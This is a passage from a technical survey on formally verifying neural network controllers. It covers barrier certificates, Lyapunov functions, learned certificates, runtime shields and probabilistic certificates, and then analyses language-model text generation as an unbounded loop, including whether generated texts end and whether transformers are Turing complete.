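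k-induction on |x| ≤ 5 fails for every k, as it did for the h–c network, because runs that start just above 4.5 can take arbitrarily long to pass 5. A better network would not enlarge the safe interval either. At x = 4.5 this one already pushes as hard as it can, so [−4.5, 4.5] is also the largest controlled invariant set.

### Barrier certificates

The k-step barrier certificates described earlier extend a method that Prajna and Jadbabaie introduced in *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates* (2004). For a system that moves in discrete steps, the conditions on the function B are:

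- B(x) ≤ 0 at every initial state.
- B(x) > 0 at every bad state.
- If B(x) ≤ 0, then B(x′) ≤ 0 for every permitted disturbance.

The set of states with B ≤ 0 is then an inductive invariant that excludes the bad states. The three conditions are initiation, exclusion and consecution, in that order. Conversely, any invariant that proves safety gives a certificate, with B = −1 inside the invariant and B = 1 outside it. In the example, B(x) = |x| − 4 is a certificate.

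Hybrid systems combine continuous motion with sudden jumps, and the third condition above is the rule for jumps. For continuous motion, Prajna and Jadbabaie require only that B does not increase at states where B = 0, since a run has to cross that boundary to escape. This condition does not guarantee safety. If x moves at constant speed 1 from −1 towards a bad region at x ≥ 1, the function B = x³ meets all the conditions, because its rate of change is 0 at x = 0, yet the run reaches the bad region. Their stricter version, in which B may not increase anywhere, does guarantee it. A discrete step can jump over the boundary, so the check for discrete steps has to cover every state inside the boundary.

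The "if" in the third condition makes the search for B non-convex. A common replacement is B(x′) ≤ σB(x) at every state, for some fixed σ ≥ 0. This implies the original condition and allows convex optimisation if B is, for example, a polynomial with unknown coefficients. Zhi and colleagues use a σ below 1, which excludes some safe systems. In the example, a constant disturbance of −0.1 holds the state at 5.5, so B(5.5) must be at most σB(5.5), and therefore 0 or less. This means 5.5 can't be classed as bad under any such certificate, even though no run from |x| ≤ 4 reaches it.

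### Lyapunov functions

A Lyapunov function V measures how far the state is from a target. It is 0 at the target and positive elsewhere, and it falls at every step within some region. For simplicity, suppose it falls by at least a fixed proportion, so that V(x′) ≤ ρV(x) for some ρ < 1. If all states with V ≤ c lie in the region, they form an invariant set, because V(x) ≤ c gives V(x′) ≤ ρc ≤ c. Applying the inequality k times gives V(xₖ) ≤ ρᵏV(x₀), so every run from this set converges to the target.

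In the example, the disturbance never stops, so the state cannot settle at 0. The target has to be the interval [−0.2, 0.2], and V is the distance from it. For |x| ≤ 4, each step multiplies V by at most 3.7/3.8. Most steps shrink it faster, and after 17 steps |x| is below 0.21 whatever the disturbance. Convergence to a single point is possible if the disturbance has no effect there. *Safe and Robust Domains of Attraction for Discrete-Time Systems* (2026) proves such convergence for ellipsoids in which V shrinks by a fixed proportion under every permitted disturbance.

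Neither safety nor convergence implies the other. The loop x′ = −x never leaves [−1, 1] once it starts there, so a barrier certificate exists for |x| ≤ 1, but every run from a nonzero state alternates between x and −x forever. In the clipped example, runs from x = 4 converge but pass through values between 2 and 3 on the way. If those values were bad, the runs would be unsafe even though V still proved convergence. A level set of V proves safety only if it contains all the initial states and no bad ones.

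### Ellipsoids and bounds on activations

Checking one endpoint was enough for a loop with a single state variable. When the loop has several state variables and the network has hundreds of units, a verifier needs a simpler description of the network.

Yin, Seiler and Arcak (2020), in *Stability Analysis using Quadratic Constraints for Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, enclose each activation function between two straight lines. The clipped controller shows the idea. For |x| ≤ 4, u always lies between −0.25x and −0.7x, which we can write as a quadratic constraint:

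(u + 0.7x)(−0.25x − u) ≥ 0.

Apart from the disturbance, the next state therefore lies between 0.5x and 0.95x, so |x′| ≤ 0.95·4 + 0.1 = 3.9. The tighter constraint relies on the induction hypothesis, |x| ≤ 4. Without a bound on x, the constraint would have to allow u = 0, and the proof would fail.

For a full network, a solver searches for a matrix P such that V(x) = xᵀPx decreases at every step for all activation values that the constraints allow. A further condition keeps the ellipsoid V(x) ≤ 1 within the region where the constraints are valid.

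Yin and colleagues applied this to a network with two layers of 32 tanh units that steers a car at 28 metres per second, with up to 10% error in the steering actuator. Adding constraints on how the activations change between steps raised the determinant of P⁻¹ from 3.2×10⁵ to 1.1×10⁶. An ellipsoid's volume is proportional to the square root of this determinant, so the certified set of starting states became about 1.85 times as large. A run that starts in this set may briefly leave it, because the proof covers the car's state together with the internal state of the actuator error. The analysis assumes a straight road, although the training included curves.

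### Intervals and parallelotopes

Interval methods are simpler, but they must account for how u depends on x, as in the room-temperature example. *Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Loops* (2023) does this by combining the plant and the controller before taking bounds. In the clipped example, the network's output stays within 0.6 of −0.4x for |x| ≤ 4. Substituting this into the plant gives 0.8x plus an error of at most 0.6 and a disturbance of at most 0.1, so |x′| is at most 3.2 + 0.6 + 0.1 = 3.9.

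Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan (2023), in *Forward Invariance in Neural Network Controlled Systems*, use such bounds in continuous time, where a box is invariant if the motion never points outwards on any of its faces. If a box fails because the system's natural directions are slanted, they change coordinates and check a parallelotope, a slanted box. From one invariant set they then compute a nested family of invariant sets. In the clipped example, successive steps likewise take [−4, 4] to [−3.9, 3.9] and then [−3.78, 3.78], narrowing towards [−0.2, 0.2], and each of these intervals is invariant.

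The test system had eight state variables, for a leading vehicle and a follower. The leader's controller had two layers of 100 ReLU units. Verifying the first parallelotope took 0.38 seconds, and computing all 93 nested sets took 40.28 seconds. Within the first parallelotope, the leader is at most 0.06 units from its resting point in each direction, while the nearest obstacle is about 3.4 units away. Its invariance proves that the vehicles stay at their destination, but not that they get there safely. *Certified Robust Invariant Polytope Training in Neural Controlled ODEs* (Harapanahalli and Coogan, 2024) handles systems with over 50 state variables by training the controller together with its invariant.

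### Proving the plant's part first

The proof about the plant can leave out the network. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, start with a control envelope, a rule that specifies the safe actions in each state. They use differential dynamic logic, a logic for programs that contain differential equations, to prove that a set is invariant under every action the envelope allows. They then need to check only a single pass through the network, to determine whether it ever chooses a forbidden action inside that set.

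The clipped example uses the set |x| ≤ 4.5. An action u is safe if 1.2x + u is between −4.4 and 4.4, since the disturbance can add at most 0.1. The verifier searches for an x in the set at which the network's output is unsafe, and finds none. A developer who retrains the network only has to repeat this search.

Realistic physics makes the rule nonlinear, but most network verifiers accept only linear conditions. Teuber and colleagues therefore approximate the rule with linear pieces and check each apparent counterexample exactly. They applied this method to eight networks that advise pilots on avoiding collisions, each with 270 ReLU units, using an invariant from earlier work on aircraft safety.

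Two of the eight networks were proved safe for all time when the other aircraft flies level, and the proofs took 0.35 and 0.28 hours. The other six were unsafe, with between 5,259 and 49,428 regions of counterexamples. In one case, the pilot has been told to climb, the network reverses the advice, and the aircraft come dangerously close six seconds later. When the other aircraft was climbing or descending, a partial search also found counterexamples for the two networks that were safe in level flight. An airship controller performed very well on average but was unsafe in large parts of its input space, because unlikely gusts could make it fail.

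### Errors in the plant model

All these proofs apply only to the plant as modelled. If the true growth factor in the clipped example is 1.3 instead of 1.2, an error of 8%, the largest invariant interval shrinks from [−4.5, 4.5] to [−3, 3]. The state then escapes from x = 4 even without a disturbance, so the proof for |x| ≤ 4 no longer holds.

A larger disturbance bound can cover such errors. If |w| ≤ d, then [−r, r] is invariant for r between 2d and 5(1 − d). For |x| ≤ 3, the wrong growth factor changes the next state by at most 0.3, so d = 0.4 covers both this error and the original disturbance. With this bound, [−3, 3] is invariant, but the smallest invariant interval grows to [−0.8, 0.8]. A bound that shrinks with |x| would be tighter near the target and reduce the smallest invariant interval to [−0.25, 0.25]. Above d = 5/7 no invariant interval exists, so engineers cannot choose an arbitrarily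 cautious bound.

Yin and colleagues use the same idea for a pendulum, whose equation contains sin θ. They replace sin θ with θ and treat the difference, which is at most 8.7% of θ for angles up to 0.73 radians, as an uncertainty. Their proof therefore covers the original equation as well as the linear approximation.

Engineers can also learn the missing part of a model from data. *Computing the Maximal Controlled Invariant Set for Neural Network Control Systems* (Ye, Zhang and Xu, 2026) approximates the largest controlled invariant set for a plant described by standard equations plus a neural network that corrects them. The result depends on how accurate the correction is, and measurements from a finite number of trips or flights cannot establish a bound on the correction's error for every state.

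### Sensors and cameras

The controller may also receive a wrong value of x. For a simple sensor, the proof can treat a bounded reading error like a disturbance. A camera is much harder to handle, because no known equation gives the image for each combination of position, lighting and weather.

Some verifiers replace the camera with a model they can analyse. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) uses a generative network to turn a state and a random input into an image. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) removes the random input, which could add variations that no real camera would produce. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) computes bounds on each pixel as objects in the scene move. In each case, the proof applies to the real camera only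 if its images match the model closely enough.

A perception contract avoids modelling images. It assigns to each state x a set M(x) of acceptable readings and makes two demands:

- Conformance: in every permitted environment, the reading at x is in M(x).
- Correctness: for any reading in M(x), the controller's action keeps the plant in the invariant set.

For the clipped controller and the set |x| ≤ 4, any reading is acceptable while |x| ≤ 2.4, because even a full push in the wrong direction leaves the next state within 4. At x = 4, the reading must be at least 1.29 so that the controller pushes back hard enough to keep the next state within 4. A sensor whose error never exceeds 2.7 meets the contract. That accuracy is enough for safety but useless for precise control, because the smallest invariant interval becomes [−3.98, 3.98].

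A verifier can prove a contract's correctness, but a camera's conformance is usually checked on samples. *Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) builds a contract for an aircraft that lands by camera. The requirement covers the approach to the runway, not unlimited time. The paper's algorithm removed lighting conditions until the correctness proof succeeded. Some of the removed conditions were close to normal daylight, but glare from a low sun hid the runway. In simulations under the removed conditions, 8 of 10 landings violated the requirement.

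Under the remaining conditions, 92.4% of about 40,000 sampled readings conformed, and all 30 simulated landings met the requirement. But the theorem applies only if every reading conforms. During those landings, 410 of 30,000 readings did not, or about 14 per landing, so the proof did not strictly apply to a typical flight. The sampled rate is also weak evidence about conditions that differ from the samples, as Li and colleagues acknowledge.

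*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) uses contracts while the car is driving. The program estimates which states could have produced each reading, and the controller acts on the riskiest of those inside the invariant set. Miao et al. tested 54 simulated driving scenarios, all of which were safe with perfect perception. With real perception software, all 45 scenarios in fog or rain ended in a collision or a lane departure. The correction made 33 of them safe and lengthened the drives by 2.8% on average. In the other 12, the true state was sometimes missing from the estimated set, so the conformance condition failed and the guarantee no longer applied.

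## Learning certificates for neural controllers and checking them

The certificates in the previous section came from short calculations or from solvers that found the coefficients of a fixed form. A certificate can also be a neural network, like some of the k-step certificates described earlier. Gradient descent finds the network's weights, and a verifier then checks whether the network meets the conditions of a barrier certificate or a Lyapunov function at every state.

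### Guess, check and correct

A learner and a verifier take turns:

1. The learner fits a candidate function to the conditions at a sample of states.
2. The verifier searches all states for one that violates a condition.
3. If it finds one, the learner adds that state to the sample and fits a new candidate.
4. If it proves that there is none, the candidate is a certificate.

This is counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS). We can try it on the two-unit network from the first section, with a′ = ReLU(b), b′ = ReLU(0.5a), start (1, 0) and property a ≤ 1. Let the candidates have the form

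B = max(a, c·b) − 1,

so that B ≤ 0 means a ≤ 1 and b ≤ 1/c. The learner only has to choose c.

Suppose the learner begins with c = 0.25, which allows b up to 4. The verifier returns the state (0, 4), whose successor (4, 0) is bad. The candidate therefore has to exclude (0, 4), so c must be above 0.25. The learner tries c = 4, and the verifier returns the initial state (1, 0), because its successor (0, 0.5) has b above the limit of 0.25. To include this successor, c must be at most 2. The learner tries c = 1.5, and the verifier accepts. A guess of c = 0.5 would also have fitted both counterexamples, but the verifier would have rejected it because of (0, 2).

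A neural certificate has many weights instead of the single number c. The learner adds up the amounts by which the conditions fail at the sampled states and reduces the total by gradient descent.

### What success and failure mean

The learner finds the function from a finite sample of states, but the verifier checks the conditions at every state. If they hold, the usual induction applies regardless of how the function was found.

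The proof depends on the verifier being correct. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, found that an earlier verifier had skipped parts of the state space when it certified a simulated aircraft with six state variables. After they corrected it, training no longer produced a certificate for that aircraft.

If the loop fails, the system may still be safe. The candidates may be too simple. With c = 0 in the example, B = a − 1 fails although the property is true. Training can also get stuck, and the verifier can run out of time. The states the verifier returns may also be unreachable.

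Zhi and colleagues saw this happen in two of their control tasks with noisy observations. Their search for an ordinary barrier certificate failed, even though simulations showed no violations. They then found certificates that satisfy the weaker two-step conditions, which proved both systems safe.

### Training the controller as well

A finished controller may have no certificate. Suppose the plant from the previous section, x′ = 1.2x + u + w with w between −0.1 and 0.1 and u between −1 and 1, is controlled by u = −0.21x. The loop starts with |x| ≤ 4, and the property is |x| ≤ 5. From x = 4, a constant disturbance of 0.1 takes the state to 4.06, then 4.12, and eventually past 5. The property is false, so training cannot produce a certificate for it.

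If the learner may also change the controller, it can use the counterexample x = 4 to correct it. A slightly stronger control input there lowers the next state, and with u = −0.225x the interval from −4 to 4 becomes invariant. Joint training can also help when a certificate exists but has a complicated shape, because the controller can change until a simpler function works. The resulting proof applies to the new controller, so it doesn't provide a guarantee about a network already in use.

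Chang, Roohi and Gao (2020), in *Neural Lyapunov Control*, trained controllers and Lyapunov functions together for continuous-time plants. The controller started from a standard linear design that is optimal close to the target. It almost always stayed linear, so the Lyapunov function was usually the only neural network.

The verifier was dReal, a solver for equations over real numbers that allows a small numerical error. If dReal reports no violation, none exists. A violation it does report may be a false alarm caused by the numerical error, but that only adds a harmless point to the training data.

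The check left out a ball of radius 0.1 or 0.2 around the target, where numerical errors are hard to avoid, so the proof covers only convergence to a neighbourhood of the target. For a two-link balancing robot, the certified domain had a radius of only 0.5, so a ball of radius 0.1 was not negligible.

Chang and colleagues reported regions of attraction (sets of starting states from which every run converges) 300% to 600% larger than those of the linear design, but they slightly relaxed the conditions on two of the four benchmarks to avoid numerical problems. Yang and colleagues also report errors and reproducibility problems in the results for systems with more than two state variables. The results for the pendulum and the path-following vehicle, which have two variables each, are therefore more dependable.

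### Asking for less outside the certified region

Many early methods required V to fall at every state in a chosen box and then looked for a level set inside it. That requirement can be impossible to meet. In the clipped example without a disturbance, a state at x = 5 stays there under the controller's full push, so no V can fall there and any box containing 5 fails.

Yang and colleagues require a fall only at states with V below a threshold ρ. For every state x in the box, either V(x) ≥ ρ, or both of these hold:

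- V(x′) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x), for a fixed κ above 0.
- x′ is in the box.

The states in the box with V < ρ then form an invariant set from which every run converges. The next state x′ must stay in the box because a discrete step could otherwise land outside it, where nobody has checked V.

The certified set may also extend to the edges of the box. In the paper's example, a plant with two variables moves 10% closer to the target at every step, and V is the squared distance to the target. The new condition certifies the whole square in which both variables lie between −1 and 1, while the older approach certifies only the disk inside it.

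Training uses gradient steps to look for violations, which is fast but can miss some. The full verifier runs only after training. For a drone with six state variables that moves in a vertical plane, the older condition never worked because the gradient search kept finding violations. Using the new condition led to a proof.

They also certified controllers that cannot see the whole state. One drone had only a distance sensor with six beams, so a second network estimated its state. The loop's state consists of the true state and the estimation error, eight numbers in total. The proof allows for a wrong initial estimate, but assumes an exact plant model and no later disturbances or sensor noise.

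### Training on the verifier's own bounds

A network without obvious counterexamples can still take hours to verify. The verifier divides the box of states into smaller boxes and computes an upper bound on the violation in each. Training on individual states lowers the violation at those states but does little to tighten the bounds.

In *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2024) train on these limits directly. If a box fails, they split it in two and continue training. For the drone with six variables, the training set grew from 46,336 boxes to 29 million, and 95.6% of them passed by the end of training. The final verifier started from these boxes and split the failing ones until all passed.

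The table below compares their results with those of Yang and colleagues, who trained on counterexamples. Each share is the certified volume divided by the volume of the box that Shi and colleagues used.

| System | Variables | Verification time, counterexamples | Verification time, bounds | Share certified, counterexamples | Share certified, bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, strong motor | 2 | 33 s | 1.8 s | 42% | 88% |
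| Pendulum, angle sensor only | 4 | 94 s | 5.3 s | 27% | 52% |
| Drone, full state | 6 | 1.1 h | 49 s | 0.06% | 1% |
| Drone, distance sensor | 8 | 8.9 h | 0.8 h | 0.0007% | 0.1% |

In the last row, the certified volume is 164 times as large as before, but volumes exaggerate differences in high dimensions. In eight dimensions, a region only 1.9 times as wide in every direction has 164 times the volume. The small shares are misleading for the same reason, since an ellipsoid that fills 1% of a six-dimensional box can be about 70% as wide as the box in every direction.

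The amount of checking still grows quickly with the number of variables. The verifier examined 154 million boxes for the drone with six variables and 2.7 billion for the one with eight. The check with eight variables did not finish in 12 hours when it didn't start from the boxes from training. Shi and colleagues list being restricted to low-dimensional systems as a limitation of their own method and of earlier ones.

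Sampling also becomes harder. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) points out that random states in a high-dimensional box almost always miss the region of attraction. Its method uses gradients to choose training states and enlarges the box during training.

Other recent work builds some of the conditions into the network. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) uses architectures that make V positive away from the target for any weights, so the verifier has less to check. It also enlarges the certified region after training, but leaves higher-dimensional systems to future work. *PolarNet* (2026) ensures V has a single critical point, which rules out minima away from the target.

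*Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) limits how fast the network's output can change as its input changes. Its verifier took about a second or less on a pendulum, while dReal ran for over an hour without an answer in two of four trials.

### Reaching a goal without passing through danger

Some tasks call for both safety and progress, such as docking a spacecraft without exceeding a speed limit. Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, use one function V with a lower bound and three constants, β < α and ε > 0:

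- V is at most β at every initial state.
- V is at least α at every unsafe state.
- From any state outside the goal with V ≤ β, one step lowers V by at least ε.

V therefore stays at or below β until the run reaches the goal, so the run enters no unsafe state on the way. The run must eventually reach the goal because V cannot keep falling by ε forever.

In the clipped example with the original controller, suppose the goal is |x| ≤ 0.5 and the unsafe states are |x| ≥ 5. Then V = |x| works with β = 4, α = 5 and ε = 0.1. V has to fall by at most 3.5 to reach the goal, so 35 steps are always enough.

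Mandal and colleagues make training easier by fixing V at a low constant on the goal and a high constant on the unsafe states. The second condition then holds automatically, and the network only has to learn V on the remaining states. For larger state spaces, they train several certificates separately and verify them jointly.

Researchers have obtained certificates for a neural controller that docks a spacecraft, including one for a nonlinear speed limit. *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers* (2024) compares verification methods on a two-dimensional version of the task. Certificates proved both safety and arrival at the goal, and k-induction proved arrival for a controller trained with verification in mind. Reachability analysis gave no formal guarantee.

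### A verified program as a shield

A developer may prefer to keep a trained network unchanged. Zhu, Magill and colleagues (2019) found in *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning* that the network verifiers of the time were ineffective for controllers that run without a time limit in complex plants. They therefore proved a property of a much simpler program and used that program to supervise the network.

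The program imitates the network's actions with a linear formula. For a pendulum with angle η and angular velocity ω, the search found −12.05η − 5.87ω. A solver then looks for a polynomial barrier certificate, which gives an inductive invariant for the plant controlled by this program. If the solver fails, the method tries again with a smaller set of starting states and covers the remaining starting states with further formulas, each with its own invariant.

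While the system runs, a model of the plant predicts where the network's next action would lead. If the predicted state is in the invariant, the action goes ahead. Otherwise the program acts instead. In both cases the state stays in the invariant, provided the model is accurate and the prediction allows for every possible disturbance.

This arrangement proves nothing about the network. In the clipped example, suppose the invariant is [−4.5, 4.5], the program is the clipped controller, and the network always outputs u = 1. At x = 2 the next state is at most 3.5, so the shield allows this action. At x = 3 the next state could be 4.7, so the program takes over and brings x down to between 2.5 and 2.7. The loop stays safe forever, although the network alone would soon drive x out of control.

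Zhu and colleagues tested 15 systems with up to 18 variables, each in 1,000 simulated runs of 5,000 steps. The network sometimes failed in eight of the systems, and the shield prevented every failure. For a pendulum that had to stay within 23 degrees of vertical, the network failed in 60 runs without the shield. With the shield, the program intervened only 65 times in five million steps. An oscillator needed 93,703 interventions, about a quarter of them unnecessary. The program alone could have controlled each system, but it took longer to settle, for example 514 steps instead of 146 in a self-driving task.

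A larger invariant restricts the network less but takes longer to find. For a row of eight cars, the search took 173 seconds with polynomials of degree 2, and the result led to 43,952 interventions. With degree 4, the search took 540 seconds and interventions fell to 37,990. With degree 8, the search found no invariant in two hours. The proofs apply to simplified plants, since the method replaces functions such as sines with polynomials and continuous motion with short time steps.

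*Scalable Synthesis of Verified Controllers in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xiong and Jagannathan, 2021) builds its shield from standard linear controllers designed only for safety, not to imitate the network. A schedule selects one of them every 100 steps. For plants with linear equations and bounded noise, the method verified systems with up to 896 variables in about 49 minutes on average. The largest system was a stack of 32 helicopter models with 28 variables each, so the result is less informative about a single complicated machine. In the paper's comparison, the tool of Zhu and colleagues found no verified controller within an hour for 13 of the 20 systems.

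Their guarantee covers only 500 or 1,000 steps, whereas the invariants of Zhu and colleagues have no time limit. The guarantee would extend to all time if they also proved that the linear controllers return every run to the set of initial states.

Xiong and Jagannathan also keep the shield on during training. A drone learning to fly in changing wind violated its safety limits 864,467 times without the shield and never with it. The shielded controllers earned higher rewards than unshielded ones on 19 of 24 systems.

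### Certificates for random disturbances

The invariants above must hold under the worst disturbance at every step. If large disturbances are possible but rare, such an invariant may not exist, and a bound on the probability of failure is more useful. A nonnegative supermartingale is a function B ≥ 0 whose average value after one step is never higher than its current value. To use it as a certificate, we also require B ≥ 1 at every bad state, and the condition on the average only has to hold at states that are not bad.

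Suppose each run stops when it first reaches a bad state. The average of B then never rises, so after n steps it is at most its starting value, B(x₀). Let p be the probability that the run has reached a bad state by then. B is at least 1 in those cases and at least 0 in all others, so its average is at least p. Therefore

p ≤ B(x₀).

The bound is the same for every n, so it also limits the probability of ever reaching a bad state. This is a case of Ville's inequality.

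For example, let a machine's error x be a whole number that starts at 2. Each step lowers it by 1 with probability 0.8 and raises it by 1 with probability 0.2. The task ends at 0, and 5 is bad. The function B = 4^(x−5) equals 1 at x = 5, and its average after a step is

0.2·4B + 0.8·B/4 = B.

The probability of failure is therefore at most 4⁻³, or 1.56%. The true value is 1.47%. The function x/5 is also a valid certificate, but it gives a bound of only 40%.

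If the machine kept running at 0 and could move back to 1 with probability 0.2, it would be certain to reach 5 eventually. We can still bound the probability of failure over a limited time. At 0, B now rises by about 0.0006 per step on average, so over 100 steps the probability of failure is at most 0.0156 + 0.0586, or about 7.4%.

A stricter condition can bound the expected time to reach the goal. If a nonnegative function falls by at least ε on average at every step outside the goal, that time is at most the function's starting value divided by ε. In the original example, x falls by 0.6 on average, so the task ends after at most 2/0.6, or about 3.3, steps on average. Lechner, Žikelić, Chatterjee and Henzinger used neural supermartingales to verify stability in *Stability Verification in Stochastic Control Systems via Neural Network Supermartingales* (2022). In 2023 they studied controllers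 that must reach a goal while avoiding danger. *Verifying Probabilistic Regions of Attraction with Neural Lyapunov Functions for Stochastic Systems* (2025) uses neural Lyapunov functions for systems with random behaviour.

Checking such a certificate requires an upper limit on the average of B over the noise, which rarely has a simple formula when B and the controller are networks. Zhi and colleagues adopt a method from Lechner and colleagues that divides the range of the noise into cells and uses the highest possible value of B in each. They do this at each point on a grid of states and require B to fall there by a margin large enough to cover the states in between. The margin depends on the grid spacing and on how steeply the plant, the controller and B can change. A grid with 100 points per variable has 10,000 points for two variables and a trillion for six, so this method too suits small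 systems.

The UniQQ tool first looks for an ordinary barrier certificate that covers every possible noise value. If it finds none, it trains a supermartingale certificate for a lower bound on the probability of staying safe and a second function for an upper bound. If the lower bound is close to 0, it computes bounds for a limited number of steps.

Training also pulls the bounds towards the frequencies seen in simulation, which improved the lower bounds by 47.5% on average. This cannot make a false bound pass, because the verifier checks the conditions afterwards. On all four control tasks, the simulated frequencies lay between the certified bounds.

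## Text generation as an unbounded loop

Text generation also takes random steps, but its state is the whole text so far, which is harder to summarise than a machine's error or a car's position.

### The loop and its state

A language model takes a sequence of tokens and assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, describe generation as repeating this prediction. Each step runs the network on the text so far, chooses a token and appends it. Generation stops after a special end-of-text token, or when the text reaches a maximum length.

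The rule for choosing the token is called the decoding rule. Ordinary sampling draws a token at random according to the network's probabilities. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token, so each text has exactly one successor.

A single pass through a transformer, the usual kind of language model, contains no loop. It has a fixed number of layers, and each layer updates the vector at every position using the vectors at earlier positions. A longer text gives each layer more positions to process but does not add layers. A loop arises only when the chosen token becomes part of the next input.

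Most software speeds up this loop with a cache. Each attention layer computes two vectors per token, a key and a value, which later positions use. Later tokens do not change these vectors, so the software stores them and processes only the newest token at each step. The text determines the cache's contents, so the cache adds nothing to the state apart from rounding errors, even though it resembles a hidden state. If the software drops old tokens but keeps entries that depend on them, the cache carries information about text that is no longer there, and a proof has to treat it as part of the state.

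Writing a long text also differs from reading one because the network's own choices become its later inputs. The certificates of Xie and Alanwar cover contexts of any length, but the context comes from outside the network, and the assumptions limit what each token can be. When the network generates text, a small change to the prompt may alter one chosen token and then every later one, and no assumption limits how far the new text can differ from the old one.

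### When the text ends

Like "the drone eventually lands", "the text eventually ends" is not a safety property. Let eₜ be the probability that step t produces the end token, given that no earlier step did. Then the probability that the text never ends is

(1 − e₁)(1 − e₂)(1 − e₃)…

If every eₜ is at least some constant c > 0, the product of the first n factors is at most (1 − c)ⁿ, which approaches 0 as n grows. The text therefore ends with probability 1, after at most 1/c steps on average.

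Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2022), in *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models*, call a model tight if its texts end with probability 1. One of their examples has only the tokens a and b. Every text starts with a, and the next token depends only on the last one:

| Last token | Next is a | Next is b | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| b | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

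The chance of ending is 0.1 after either token, so the model is tight. If b could only be followed by another b, every text that reached b would run forever, and only a third of texts would end.

A model can also be tight when its chance of ending approaches 0. Du and colleagues prove that a model is tight exactly when some eₜ equals 1 or the sum e₁ + e₂ + e₃ + … is infinite. They construct one recurrent network that is tight and one that is not. In the tight network, eₜ is 1/(t + 1), so the chance that a text continues past n steps is the product ½ · ⅔ · ¾ · … of n terms, which equals 1/(n + 1). Its texts end with probability 1, although their average length is infinite. The other network uses a ReLU unit to count the tokens, and its chance of ending after n tokens is 1/(eⁿ + 1), where e is the constant 2.718…. These chances (0.5, 0.27, 0.12, …) have a finite sum, and about 30% of the network's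 texts never end.

Du and colleagues also prove that every transformer with a fixed number of layers is tight. Attention takes weighted averages, so the network's vectors, and therefore its scores for the next token, stay bounded however long the text is. Softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, then gives the end token a probability above some fixed positive c. The proof does not apply to output functions that can assign a probability of exactly 0. It also does not show how large c is, and if c were one in a billion, texts could still average up to a billion tokens.

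A maximum length gives a simpler proof, because the number of tokens left falls by one at every step. However, the cap can stop a text in the middle of a sentence or before a closing bracket.

### Decoding rules that remove the end token

Most systems exclude very unlikely tokens when sampling, because such tokens tend to spoil a text. This can also exclude the end token.

In the a–b model, greedy decoding always chooses a after a, so it generates a forever. Nucleus sampling keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose total probability exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 0.8, it keeps a and b after a, but only b after b. It never keeps the end token, so every text is endless even though the model is tight.

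Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2020), in *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding*, prove that any decoding rule that always excludes at least the least likely token can produce text that never ends. They construct a recurrent network that ranks the end token last in every context. Its texts end with probability 1 under ordinary sampling, but they never end under greedy decoding, nucleus sampling or sampling from a fixed number of top candidates.

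In a further experiment, trained recurrent networks continued sentences from Wikipedia until they stopped or reached a limit of 1,500 tokens, more than ten times the length of the longest training sequence. With greedy decoding, plain recurrent networks reached the limit in 12.35% of cases and LSTMs in 1.53%. With nucleus sampling at a threshold of 0.2, the rates were 0.06% for plain networks and 0.13% for LSTMs, and with ordinary sampling neither reached the limit. GPT-2, a transformer with 117 million parameters, reached a limit of 500 tokens in 37.91% of cases with greedy decoding. Some of these texts might have ended later, so the figures are evidence of endless text rather than proof.

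One remedy is to put the end token back among the candidates at every step. Its probability is then at least what the network assigned, so the constant c still applies. This does not help greedy decoding, which may never pick the end token even when it is a candidate.

For greedy decoding, Welleck and colleagues change the network's output so that each step multiplies the probability of continuing by a factor of at most 1 − ε. After t steps, the probability of ending is therefore at least 1 − (1 − ε)ᵗ. Once this passes one half, the end token is the most likely one, so greedy decoding chooses it and stops. This takes at most about 700 steps with ε = 0.001 and about 7,000 with ε = 0.0001, which is consistent with the few texts that still passed the 1,500-token limit at the smaller value. The GPT-2 version used ε = 0.0025 and always stopped within 500 tokens, but its perplexity, a measure of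 prediction error, rose from 20.9 to 27.3.

### Generation as computation

A text without a length limit can serve as the working memory of a computer. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, has a finite list of rules and an unlimited tape that it reads and writes. Suppose a language model can simulate every Turing machine described in its prompt, and writes a forbidden token when the simulated machine halts. An algorithm that decided for every prompt whether the forbidden token ever appears would then solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do. Safety is therefore undecidable for such models, as it is for iterated ReLU networks.

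Researchers have proved that transformers can do this under several sets of assumptions. Pérez and colleagues proved it in 2021 using internal numbers of unlimited precision. Merrill and Sabharwal later proved it using numbers whose length in bits grows only with the logarithm of the text's length. Both proofs assume that the network can consult the whole text, however long it becomes.

Li and Wang (2025), in *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete*, fix both the number of parameters and their precision. Their network attends only to a window of recent tokens, which works like a queue where new tokens enter at one end and old ones leave at the other. The window has to grow in proportion to the memory the computation needs.

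The simulation can be slow. According to *Efficient Turing Machine Simulation with Transformers* (2025), Li and Wang's construction may need about s tokens for each step of a machine that uses s memory cells. *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (2026) reduces the number of tokens by running the same layers several times before each one. Ignoring constant factors, a machine with 10,000 cells could need 100 tokens per step without this repetition. With ten repetitions, it could need 10 tokens per step and a tenth of the window. A verifier would then have to unroll the part of the loop that runs inside each pass.

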